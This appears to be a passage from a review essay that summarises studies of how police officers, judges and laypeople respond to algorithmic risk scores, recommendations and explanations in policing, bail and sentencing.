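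### Retired police officers and patrol maps

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) gave professionals explanations. Their study is only indirect evidence about criminal risk scores because it concerns predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen, not whether a particular person will reoffend.

The participants were 12 Dutch police officers who had retired in the previous five years, and 180 laypeople recruited online. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of discussions about the EU's new AI law. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes of the kind an officer might keep and chose a place on a map to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, while others saw a text explanation, a visual one, or both (a "hybrid"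 explanation). The explanations covered the assistant's confidence, the percentage each factor contributed, and what the assistant was uncertain about.

Officers who saw hybrid explanations reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But the 12 officers were split into four groups of about three, and the paper reports no significance test for this difference. The form of explanation had no significant effect on laypeople's trust, although they rated the visual and hybrid versions as useful.

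Explanations did not help laypeople or officers decide when to follow the assistant. Officers picked the right place in about four rounds out of eight, and laypeople in about three. The researchers had set the right answers in advance, and the notes were right in five rounds and the assistant in four. Someone who always followed the notes would have done better than the average officer.

The assistant was also fictional. The researchers describe it as "hypothetically trained" on Dutch crime data and wrote its explanations from a template, so there was no working model to which the explanations could be faithful or unfaithful. The experiment could test whether people found the explanations convincing or useful, but not whether people can detect an unfaithful one.

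Some officers objected to the system itself. One wrote that using AI for this purpose was wrong "because you cannot train a system to do policing". That officer had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 beforehand and was in the group that received no explanations, so a bad explanation can't have caused this view. Two others said that AI lacks human intuition and experience, or that it rarely captures how offenders think. The paper quotes the comment that gave it its title without naming the speaker or including any further reasoning.

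According to research on biased policing data cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, police who patrol one neighbourhood heavily record more crime there, and a system trained on those records sends them back. Suppose an officer reads that past crime records contributed 45% to the system's choice. If the officer thinks those records mostly show where police have patrolled, the explanation gives no reason to trust the system more. The same argument applies to a risk score that depends on prior arrests.

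### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges who use risk scores in court are the most relevant group, but researchers can rarely control what these judges see. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) relied instead on a change in Kentucky law. The state had used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score, but no recommendation for those with high scores. Kentucky calculated the scores the same way throughout the period Albright studied.

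Her data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She compared how decisions changed for low and moderate scores with how they changed for high scores. The law increased release without money bail by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, judges released about 32% of all defendants on these terms. An increase of half would bring that to about 48%, so judges evidently still departed from the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered. They could depart from it by phone, with a reason as short as "flight risk".

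The law also required judges to consider the risk level. Doing so had been optional, but Albright estimates that judges already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the new requirement, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

She argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a released defendant was arrested again or missed court. In her model, a judge compares the criticism expected from each choice. In an invented example, a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and detaining him would bring the judge 1 unit of criticism. If the judge releases him without money bail, he has a 20% chance of being arrested again or missing court, which would bring 4 units. The expected criticism is 0.5 units for money bail and 0.8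 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the law recommends release, the judge can blame the legislature for a bad outcome, and the 4 units might fall to 2. The expected criticism for release is then 0.4 units, so the judge releases him, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Albright didn't observe judges' motives directly, but her results fit this account better than the idea that the recommendation gave judges new information about risk, because it followed automatically from a risk level that most of them had already been using. Judges can therefore follow a tool more often without finding it more convincing.

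The tool was a simple checklist that added up points, the type of model that Rudin favours. An official could easily have read out the calculation, but officials told judges only the resulting level, which was "moderate" for both a defendant with 6 points and one with 13. Judges also heard facts about the defendant and the alleged offence, so they could guess at the reasons. The study shows how judges responded to a label and a recommendation, but not whether they would have accepted an explanation.

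The effect on releases was much smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67% after the state made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points. These figures count everyone released from jail, including people who paid money bail. Some defendants whom judges released without money bail because of the law would presumably have paid bail and been released anyway.

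### Sentencing in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended no jail or prison for non-violent offenders who scored below a cutoff, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders who scored above one. Judges could depart from the guidelines in either case.

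Offenders just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical, so comparing them shows how much influence the recommendation had. Non-violent offenders who just qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the non-violent offenders for whom the tool recommended diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

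Age accounted for many of the departures. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) suggest that judges had aims other than preventing crime. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

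If a Virginia judge learned that Cole, the invented 22-year-old, received a high score mainly because of age, the explanation might help her depart from the score by showing her which part to discount. A researcher who measured only how often she followed the score would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed to convince her.

The study can't show whether this happens. It compares defendants with scores on either side of a cutoff. Judges had the same tool for both groups, so the comparison measures the effect of a recommendation. It does not test whether judges knew which facts had produced the score or would have decided differently if they had.

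Judges also treated race differently from the crowd workers in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, who lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. Slides for an earlier version of Albright's paper similarly report that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The 2025 version does not list this among its main results, so the Kentucky finding is weaker evidence than the Virginia one. Still, crowd workers seem to be a poor guide to how judges adjust scores by race.

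The sex offender results fit Albright's theory about blame. The tool only authorised longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they treated leniently reoffended. If so, judges may value an explanation partly because they can cite it in their defence, which requires it to be plausible but not necessarily faithful.

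### Randomising what a judge sees

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes the judge as seeing the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions should therefore come from the score. But the trial compared decisions made with and without a score, so it too does not show what an explanation would add.

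Raji and Liu also doubt that such a trial can predict what would happen if the judge saw a score in every case. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees scores only half the time may ignore them. In a simple version of their model, a judge follows the tool only if more than a certain share of her cases come with a score. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in 50% of cases will find no effect, although she would follow the tool if the court adopted it fully. They also consider judges who follow a tool less after it has labelled many people high risk, or after they have seen it make mistakes.

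Raji and Liu do not discuss explanations, but a trial that showed them in only half of a judge's cases could also miss their effect. After reading 50 attributions, she would know that the model gives young defendants higher scores, and she would remember this when the next score appeared without an attribution. Her decisions might then look the same in both sets of cases even if the explanations had changed how she used every score. Researchers could avoid this by giving explanations to some judges and only scores to others, but that would require many more judges than the one in Dane County.
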